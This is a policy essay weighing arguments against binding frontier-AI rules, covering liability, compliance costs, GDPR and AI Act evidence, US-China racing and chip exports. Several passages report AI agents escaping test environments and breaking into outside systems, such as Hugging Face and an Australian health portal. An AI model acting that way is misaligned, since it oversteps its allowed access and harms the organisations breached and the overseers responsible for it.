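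Bonta wants court-ordered changes, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that his complaint alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the fine.

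No court has ruled on the allegations. Even so, the suit is the best evidence defenders of existing law have, because Bonta used general statutes to challenge the testing of an unreleased model, and did so about four months after the incident. But he had to start from what OpenAI disclosed. His office told reporters that it still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because the company hasn't answered its detailed questions.

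No US regulator had clear authority to act earlier by inspecting the test environment and ordering repairs. The FDA can review a medical device built on a frontier model, and the road-safety regulator can recall a car that uses one, but neither supervises training. The government's access to new models under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. California's SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, the law requires reports only of incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

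Four nonprofits have asked the courts to fill this gap. On 12 November 2026 they sued five developers to stop work on systems that they say spread bioweapons and cyberattacks (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubt that such suits can succeed before a disaster happens. Opponents of rules should hope these lawyers are right, because a judge who could halt a training run would have the power of a licensing agency without its published standards or technical staff.

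### Harm that nobody traces

Lawsuits deter a company only if it expects victims to identify it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that litigation works most smoothly when responsibility can be traced directly. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three hadn't noticed. If Anthropic had kept quiet, those two could hardly have sued. If a company cares only about money and expects victims to trace one such intrusion in ten, it will take about a tenth of the care it should.

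In other cases, the culprit will be known but the model's contribution will be uncertain. If a terrorist uses a model to help make a pathogen, the victims' families have to show that the model made a difference, when he might have managed with textbooks and another company's chatbot. The developer may also hold the only complete logs of his exchanges with the model. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to how much of the planning the human and the AI each did. The paper acknowledges that this approach is strongest where a court can reconstruct their interaction, and that other cases will need strict liability, insurance or regulatory oversight.

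Opponents can reply that courts already handle uncertain causes in cases about drugs and pollution, and that victims can demand records once they sue. Both points are true, but neither helps a victim who doesn't know that anything happened.

### Damage larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion, and a $5 billion safeguard would remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing $2 trillion. The safeguard is worth its cost to society because it prevents an expected loss of $20 billion. But the developer can lose at most $200 billion, so it would expect to save only $2 billion and has a financial reason to skip the safeguard. Bankruptcy would also leave most victims unpaid.

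Strict liability, which would make the developer pay without proof of carelessness, doesn't solve this, but it would remove the argument about foreseeability, which would help in the Hugging Face case. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *Law Proofing the Future* considers it a viable option for AI, although tort law has mostly required proof of carelessness instead.

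Compulsory insurance is a more direct answer. An insurer that must pay for an accident has reason to inspect the developer beforehand and charge more for bad practices. In the example, the developer would have to carry at least $300 billion of cover, at premiums that fully reflected its precautions, for buying the safeguard to make financial sense. In the nuclear industry, the obvious precedent, American reactor owners must buy private insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. Together these provide only about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about losses above that. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but it treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem.

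The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that when a company causes harm it can pay for, and the same failure could easily have been catastrophic, courts should add punitive damages for the risk it ran, to deter larger accidents. The Hugging Face intrusion is close to the kind of case he has in mind. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the actual loss, which would be too little for a near miss that might have done a few million dollars of damage and risked billions.

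Legislatures could also amend existing statutes one at a time. The EU did this in its revised product liability directive of 2024, which covers software and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The United States could make it an offence to recklessly let an AI agent break into computers, and California could extend its reporting duty to escapes during testing. These amendments are smaller changes than creating a new agency, and they answer several of the objections. But a reporting duty is still a binding rule on developers, and a company that can't train a model without insurance needs an insurer's permission instead of an official's. Someone who accepts both the reporting duty and the insurance requirement no longer holds that existing law is enough, though they may still prefer to change it as little as possible.

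### Limiting liability as well

Some opponents want to weaken the existing law they rely on. The legislative plan the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 would stop states from penalising developers when others use their models to break the law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would have protected developers from many lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals using their products, if the developers published technical information about those products. Argentina's government also has a limited-liability plan.

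There are decent reasons for some of these limits. A developer that must pay for every crime committed with its model may withdraw a tool useful to millions, and the criminal deserves the blame in any case. A cap on damages can also be fair if the developer accepts something in return. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours limited liability only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, and the developer would have to pay up to the limit even if it had not been careless.

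A government that limits developers' liability without asking for anything in return has a weaker case that existing law is enough. Victims of a cyberattack can rarely collect from an anonymous criminal abroad, so if they can't sue the developer either, they bear the loss themselves. It then makes little sense to argue that preventive rules are unnecessary because the courts will deal with any harm.

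## The argument that rules cost more than they save

Governments that limit developers' liability usually want to keep down the cost of building AI. Opponents of preventive rules also argue from cost. They say that even if a rule prevents some harm, it may cost people more than the harm would have. Someone can believe this and still think that frontier AI is dangerous, that existing law has gaps, or that some rules are acceptable. Londono (2026), for example, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wants light-touch regulation that deals with the main concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation".

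### Three different costs

Compliance spending is what a developer pays for the staff, lawyers, auditors and documents it needs to obey a rule. It counts against the rule only if the developer wouldn't have spent the money on safety anyway and the safety it buys is worth less than the money. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites a report on Europe's competitiveness in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that accumulated rules raise compliance costs and make it harder for new firms to enter a market.

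Delay is a separate cost, because a developer loses sales while it waits for a test or approval before releasing a finished model. For this argument to hold, opponents must assume that the company would otherwise have released the model sooner, and that any safety gained from the extra time is worth less than the lost sales.

The public also loses the use of a model while a rule delays it. This opportunity-cost argument assumes that the benefits are large, that the rule is holding them back rather than something else, such as slow adoption, and that they exceed the harm the rule prevents. Economists have made the same complaint about drug approval since the 1970s. If an official approves a dangerous drug, newspapers report on the victims, but a patient who dies waiting for a good drug usually never knows it existed. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

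### French firms with 49 employees

The best measurement of how rules affect invention comes from French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must, among other duties, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll and form a health and safety committee. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used tax and patent records for 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007 to study how invention changed around that threshold.

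Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent dips just below 50 employees. The economists also looked at firms whose export markets grew, which normally leads to more patents. Firms with just under 50 employees responded much less. This second test is better because a firm doesn't control foreign demand.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they treated the rules as a tax on the profits of every firm above the line. In their model, with its baseline settings, the effort a firm puts into innovation is proportional to

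- (1 − t)² if the firm is already above the line, and
- (1 − nt)² if it is one product short of it,

where t is the tax rate and n is the number of products at which the tax begins. The n is there because a firm that crosses the line pays the tax on everything it already makes as well as on the new product. They estimate t at 2.6 per cent, and n works out at about 14. So a firm above the line cuts its effort by about 5 per cent, while a firm about to cross it cuts its effort by about 60 per cent. For the economy as a whole, innovation falls by 5.7 per cent, annual growth drops from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent, and people lose the equivalent of at least 2.2 per cent of their consumption.

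That loss doesn't account for any gains to French workers, since the model treats the rules purely as a tax. The sample also leaves out the largest firms. The damage was confined to incremental patents. Aghion and colleagues think that a firm willing to cross the threshold where the rules apply will attempt an innovation big enough to justify it. A summary of the research published by the Cato Institute includes this caveat.

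Frontier developers are large companies attempting radical innovation, so this evidence suggests that rules would hurt them less than most companies. But I wouldn't put much weight on that, because an earlier comparison across countries, which the paper cites, found that strict job protection hurt radical innovation but not incremental innovation. The finding about thresholds applies better to frontier AI. If all of a law's duties begin at one level of revenue, a growing company has some reason to stay below it, although a safety plan and a few incident reports cost little compared with half a billion dollars in sales.

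### Apps and venture capital under the GDPR

Opponents of AI rules more often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since 25 May 2018 it has restricted what companies may do with Europeans' personal data. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 4 per cent of its annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2 per cent. The missing apps included some that would have become hits, because nobody can predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell almost as sharply as the total number of new apps. In the paper's model, consumers lose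 32 per cent of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

The paper had not gone through peer review, and it lacks a good comparison group, since the GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data. In a reply, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which served Europeans under the same law, had no similar drop.

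Google's purge can't explain all the lost apps, however. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably did drive out some apps, but the figure of a third looks too high.

The evidence on investment is stronger. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, and early-stage deals fell by 34 per cent. A relative fall can overstate the global loss, because an investor who moves one deal from Berlin to Boston widens the gap by two deals without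 changing the total. But the economists found a similar fall when they compared the EU with countries other than the United States.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2 per cent in relative terms.

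These studies are good evidence that a broad digital law can discourage start-ups, at least in its first year. They are much weaker evidence about a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers, because the GDPR applies to two-person companies as well as Google. They also don't measure the value of the privacy that people gained.

### What the AI Act requires, and estimates of its cost

People often confuse two sets of rules in the EU's AI Act. The high-risk rules cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models bind the companies that develop those models, and have applied since August 2025.

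Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. If training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet the Act's heavier requirements for risk, incident reporting and security. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

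The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, fine developers, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, extended the office's supervision to most products that a developer, or another company in the same group, builds on the developer's own model, and to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

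Most estimates of the EU AI Act's cost concern the high-risk rules. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros to bring a typical high-risk system worth 170,000 euros into compliance, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros to have it checked. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, put the total cost to the European economy at 31 billion euros over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on the study behind the official figures, replied that the think tank had applied a worst-case cost far too widely, since only a small share of AI systems would count as high-risk.

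The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that a package of changes to AI, privacy and data law could save businesses up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the projected savings an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation". The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) lists more specific complaints from start-ups about overlapping transparency duties, duplicate assessments and enforcement that differs from country to country. The forum speaks for companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but its complaint about duplicate paperwork is still fair.

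### Does the Omnibus prove the critics right?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. It also softened a duty to train staff and extended relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

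Opponents can quote the law's preamble, where legislators give their reasons. In the second recital, the legislators acknowledge "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", which they attribute to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. Companies faced a deadline for meeting requirements that nobody had yet explained in detail. This was a serious failure of planning, but it doesn't show that the duties would cost more than they save once the standards exist.

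The legislators didn't abandon the duties either. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) tells businesses that they have more time but not materially less work. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likewise warns against reading the law as a broad pause. The law also added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The duties on frontier developers stayed on schedule, and the regulator supervising those developers got more power.

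Supporters can say that the EU noticed a mistake and corrected it about eight months after the Commission proposed the change, before the duties took effect. This is some evidence against the claim that governments can't fix a bad technology law. But a company that prepared early had already spent its money, and one that waited didn't know until July whether it was about to break the law. Postponing a duty is also easier than repealing one, so we can't tell from the Omnibus what would happen if the high-risk rules turned out to be wrong in substance.

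### Two weeks of sales

Take a developer whose sales run at 47 billion dollars a year. Two weeks of sales are worth

47 × 2/52 = 1.8 billion dollars.

If a rule delays a new model by two weeks, the most the developer could lose in that time is two weeks' sales, and only if it had nothing else to sell. Normally it would keep selling its older models. If the new model would have raised sales by a fifth, the delay costs about $360 million in sales, and less than that in profit. The loss would be larger if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there.

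The Commission hopes to save businesses across the EU an estimated 5 billion euros over three years, under several laws, or about 1.7 billion euros a year if spread evenly. This one developer sells roughly that much in two weeks. Its own compliance bill would be far smaller. If it employed 200 people solely on compliance at 500,000 dollars each (an invented but generous figure), it would spend 100 million dollars a year, or about 0.2 per cent of sales.

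Paperwork is therefore a weak reason for a company of this size to oppose a rule. Delay is a better one, but the European and American frontier laws don't impose a waiting period. Opponents can reply that required tests take time and that cautious lawyers delay releases even when no official does. For example, Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information.

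Delays also happen without a statute. The voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409 can take up to 30 days, and the export control directive of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Both are longer than the delay in the example.

### What the public loses by waiting

The public's loss could be far larger than the developer's. According to TechRepublic, Elon Musk told the G20 meeting in September 2026 that AI could expand the world economy by 20 to 30 per cent and that strict intervention would hold it back. The world economy produces about 120 trillion dollars a year, so the lower figure would add 24 trillion a year. If that gain built up evenly over twenty years, a rule that delayed it by two weeks would cost the world about 46 billion dollars a year during that time, or over 900 billion in total.

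This is the strongest version of the cost argument, but it assumes that delaying a model's release delays everything after it. If AI spreads as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a two-week delay in release will hardly affect a hospital that needs three years to adopt a new system.

Italy provided a small test in 2023, when its privacy regulator's order led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. So losing a tool people already use does damage, but they adapt quickly. The study doesn't measure what people lose when a better model arrives late and they still have the old one.

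The greater AI's benefits, the more harm an accident also does by delaying them. Suppose a serious accident would set the technology back by two years, because customers lose confidence or governments panic. That is 52 times as long as a two-week review. If every week of delay does the same harm, the review is worth having when it lowers the chance of such an accident by at least 1 in 52, or about 2 percentage points. The size of AI's benefits doesn't change this threshold, because larger benefits make both delays more harmful in the same proportion. Someone who expects enormous benefits therefore has no more reason than anyone else to skip the review, unless they also think that accidents are very unlikely or that the review wouldn't prevent them.

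Nuclear power is the usual example of such a setback. American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, though high costs and weak demand were already hurting the industry. The accident created the political demand for many of the stricter rules that opponents of regulation blame for the setback. Those rules did make reactors slower and more expensive to build.

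### Small firms and uncertain investors

Supporters of frontier laws say most of the evidence on cost concerns small firms, which these laws largely exempt. Opponents reply that rules written for large developers also end up affecting smaller companies. A large developer can write its new duties into contracts with suppliers and customers. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model heavily enough can count as the developer of a new one. A threshold measured in computation stays fixed while computation gets cheaper, so a medium-sized company may cross it in a few years.

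The GDPR offers some support for this worry. Jian Jia, one of the economists behind the venture capital study, told INFORMS that many young companies may base their compliance strategies on those of larger platforms, which could raise their costs further. California's revenue test keeps its heavier duties from spreading to smaller companies this way, and the state must review its definitions every year. The worry is more reasonable in the EU, where the basic duties for general-purpose models have no revenue test.

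Clear rules can also attract investment, since investors dislike not knowing what the law will be. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that businesses often want clarity about existing rules more than different ones. Opponents can answer that a clear rule may still be expensive, and that clarity tends to come late. More than a year after the AI Act entered into force, the same document listed at least nine sets of guidance on the Act that the Commission still had to issue.

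The venture capital study suggests that investors pulled back partly because compliance was expensive and partly because nobody knew what regulators would accept. It doesn't estimate how much of the 26 per cent fall came from each, so it doesn't settle whether investors mainly need lighter rules or clearer ones.

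## The argument that rules would hand the lead to China

A rule that costs developers very little could still be a mistake if it let a rival country overtake them. American opponents of binding rules often say this about China. Their argument has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings lasting military and economic power.
2. Binding rules slow down the country that adopts them.
3. China would not slow down in return.
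4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers the rules reduce.

President Trump has asserted the first three. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him telling reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins". The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he told CBS the same month that he didn't mind guardrails but would not accept regulations that put the United States in "a deep second position". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he added in the same interview that China had no guardrails and would develop the technology whatever the United States did. Meta also warns that even a month's delay could cost the United States its lead.

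Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supplies the fourth premise. He calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says the best defence is for American labs to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Marc Andreessen went further in his 2023 essay, calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI and saying that Beijing saw the technology as a way to control its population.

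### Racing and holding back

A simple game shows why the third premise matters. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for the United States and the second is how good it is for China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

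If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore the better choice for each country, whatever the other does. Both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in it a country that holds back alone makes itself worse off.

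Now suppose that racing is dangerous, because a developer in a hurry might release a system it can't control. If this lowers a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, the United States does better by holding back when China holds back, since it then gets 3. If China races, racing is still better. Each country's best choice is therefore to do what the other does. This is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

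Trust then decides the matter. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States can expect

- 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back, and
- 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing.

Holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Someone can therefore think that racing is dangerous, want both countries to stop, and still sensibly favour racing because they don't trust China.

Verification can help even in the original game. Suppose both countries agree to hold back and one of them cheats. If the other finds out in time, it races too and both get 2. Otherwise, the cheat gets 4. If the probability of being caught in time is *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*d* on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement whenever *d* is above one-half. So inspectors need to catch most violations early, but not all of them. This is hard with AI because satellite photographs can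 show a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

If the danger is even greater when both countries neglect safety, the payoff when both race might drop from 2 to 0.5. The United States should then hold back no matter what China does. People who want the United States to slow down alone have to believe something like this, and also that an accident in China would do limited damage in the United States, which is doubtful for an engineered pandemic.

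Much of the dispute is about which of these games the two countries are playing. In September, Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and in November he told CBS that the risks were manageable. If he is right, the original payoffs are roughly correct. Many of his critics agree with him about Beijing's intentions but think AI is more dangerous than he does.

In the game, a rule also counts as a decision to hold back. Proposals to slow or pause development fit that description, but California's SB 53 doesn't, because a company can write, publish and follow a safety plan while developing AI as fast as it likes. To use the game against a law like that, opponents have to show that the law would slow developers enough to matter.

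### The guardrails China has

Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is wrong. Besides the interim measures on generative AI, China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022 and on synthetic images and voices since 2023. Since September 2025 it has also required providers to label AI-generated content.

The security assessment under the interim measures is fairly demanding. Under a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, a provider had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing its model's output. A separate bank had to contain at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of them in testing. To stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything, the standard also required at least 500 questions the model should answer, and the model could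 refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the national registration.

Defenders of the race argument reply, with good reason, that these rules mainly concern a model's public output and much less its capabilities. The interim measures require content to uphold "core socialist values", and they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without going through the assessment. China's national AI safety framework of September 2025 does discuss loss of control, but it is guidance with no penalties.

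So the Chinese rules give little reason to think that Beijing would match an American law on catastrophic risk. They are better evidence against the second premise. Chinese developers have had to pass an official assessment before launching a public chatbot, which is more than any American state requires, and they have still stayed close to the frontier. Opponents of rules can answer that training a model to avoid forbidden subjects is cheaper than testing whether it could help someone build a weapon, and that an authoritarian government can waive its rules for a company it needs.

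According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump's interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump replied that whatever President Xi says there is law. If so, Xi could order Chinese developers to slow down without passing a statute. He could also cancel the order the next day, so other governments would want a way to check that it was still in force.

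### How long a seven-month lead would last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The institute was not comparing countries, but many of the best open-weight models were Chinese. Both estimates are about a year old.

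Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Defenders of the race argument say a lead this small is easily lost. Whether a rule would end that lead depends on what the rule slows down.

If a rule delays each release by two weeks but training continues in the meantime, the lead shrinks once, from about thirty weeks to twenty-eight. Meta's month would cut it by about a seventh. A rule that slowed research itself would do more damage, because the loss would grow every year. If China kept up its present pace and American research slowed by 5 per cent, the United States would lose about 0.6 months a year, and a seven-month lead would last nearly twelve years. With a 25 per cent slowdown, it would last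 a little over two. Licensing each training run might conceivably slow research that much, but publishing a safety plan would not.

These figures leave out the fact that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, since developers everywhere learn from what the leading models can do. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. To the extent that Chinese companies copy American models, slower American releases would slow them too.

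The first premise is harder to test. The United States led in nuclear weapons by about four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, but this didn't bring lasting dominance. Defenders can reply that AI is different because a good model helps its developer build the next one, so a lead of a few months could keep growing. That is possible, but a developer whose models improve that quickly also has less time to check each one, which makes the lone racer's payoff of 4 look too high.

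This view is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's. If AI is a normal technology that spreads over decades, a country gains most by putting it to good use, and having the best model seven months early matters much less. An opponent of rules should probably not argue both that AI is too ordinary to need them and that it is too decisive to slow down.

### Chips for the rival

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and the United States limits which ones China can buy. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, China's shortage of chips probably protects the American lead far more than the lack of a federal safety law does.

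In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Chinese companies can no longer freely use advanced chips in overseas data centres, and that foreign manufacturers need an American licence to make advanced chips for them. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. It's hard to see how a duty to report safety incidents could hold back an American developer nearly as much.

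But the same department had earlier approved large sales to China. Its licensing records, which a House committee released on 19 November, cover nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that 272,000 of the chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are now on a Pentagon list of companies accused of aiding China's military, though only Tencent was formally on it when Commerce approved the licences.

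A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might make use of 40 per cent of that. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips. If they were all H200s and it could run them together, they would perform

150,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that rate, Tencent would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 19 days.

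Critics say these approvals contradict the race argument. The administration seems to have been willing to sell China the means to catch up, while maintaining that it can't spare a few weeks for safety tests. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration had put "our national security and technology edge at risk", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, has also attacked the sales, and McGuire doubts that Commerce carried out a serious security review.

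Trump defended chip sales to China on 20 November, saying that if American companies don't sell them, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Selling older chips might keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers and take customers away from Chinese suppliers. Nvidia and AMD likewise argue that exports help national security. The strategy is coherent, but its strongest advocates are the people selling the chips, and it relies on a fine judgment about how much to help a competitor.

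The approvals also had less effect than the totals suggest. Lau and colleagues report that none of the chips had shipped by May. The first deliveries came in August, after Beijing relaxed its own block on imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. James (2026) adds in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The records are therefore better evidence of what the administration would permit than of any help China received.

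Beijing's block is some evidence against the third premise. China kept out chips that its own developers could have used, apparently to build up its domestic chip industry. It was willing to give up some speed in AI, though for self-sufficiency rather than safety.

Export controls are themselves binding rules, and they cost American companies sales. Anyone who supports them to preserve the American lead over China already accepts that the state may restrict the AI industry when the danger is serious enough.

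### Comparing a Chinese lead with an accident

The fourth premise compares two bad outcomes, but a rule changes only how likely each is. Suppose a rule raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 1 percentage point and lowers the chance of a catastrophic accident by 2 points. To oppose the rule on these grounds, someone must think a Chinese lead would be more than twice as bad as the accident. Many people would say it is if they expect a Chinese lead to mean permanent domination by an authoritarian state, but it's much harder to make that claim if they expect several years of stronger competition from Chinese companies.

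Bessent's evidence is weak. He told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. American models may still be the best defence against Chinese ones, but a larger lead over China wouldn't have prevented either incident.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

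The United States and China have meanwhile been talking about the dangers of AI. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The two governments talked again around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Trump still said publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

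A day or two later, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical, but the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times.

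Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The agreement also has little to do with the AI race, since a country can keep humans in charge of its missiles while training models as fast as possible. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition.

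Trump's other announcement could matter more. He said on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If Xi means it, the third premise is in doubt, because the strongest reason for racing was that China would race regardless.

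Neither government has said what the guardrails would require, however. In both of the games above, a leader who planned to race would also say that he favoured restraint, since he would want the other side to slow down. Unless these statements can be checked, they shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of *p* much. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

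The incident channel is a more practical test, because it requires both governments to find out what their own companies are doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The United States has no such federal requirement, and California's reporting duty didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. The administration could rely on voluntary reports, but Beijing would then hear only about incidents that American companies chose to disclose to Washington.

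## The argument that rules give officials and large firms too much power

Some opponents of frontier AI laws think any government with the power to approve models will eventually use it to control what people say, study or sell. China's rules on what chatbots may say are an example of what they fear. Others are more afraid of the largest developers, which they expect to help write the rules and then use them to shut out competitors.

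Critics often complain that rules give too much power to both officials and large companies, but the two complaints have different remedies. Someone who distrusts officials wants the state to have fewer powers, while someone who distrusts large companies may want it to enforce antitrust law more strictly.

### The power to withhold permission

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 not to regulate AI preventively. Infobae's *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA* (2026) reports that he described the state as men, officials and bureaucrats rather than an abstract being, and said that giving it control over innovation lets some people limit what others create. He also argued that the fears that accompany great technological changes do not justify extending state control, according to Aries Online's *Milei en la ONU*.

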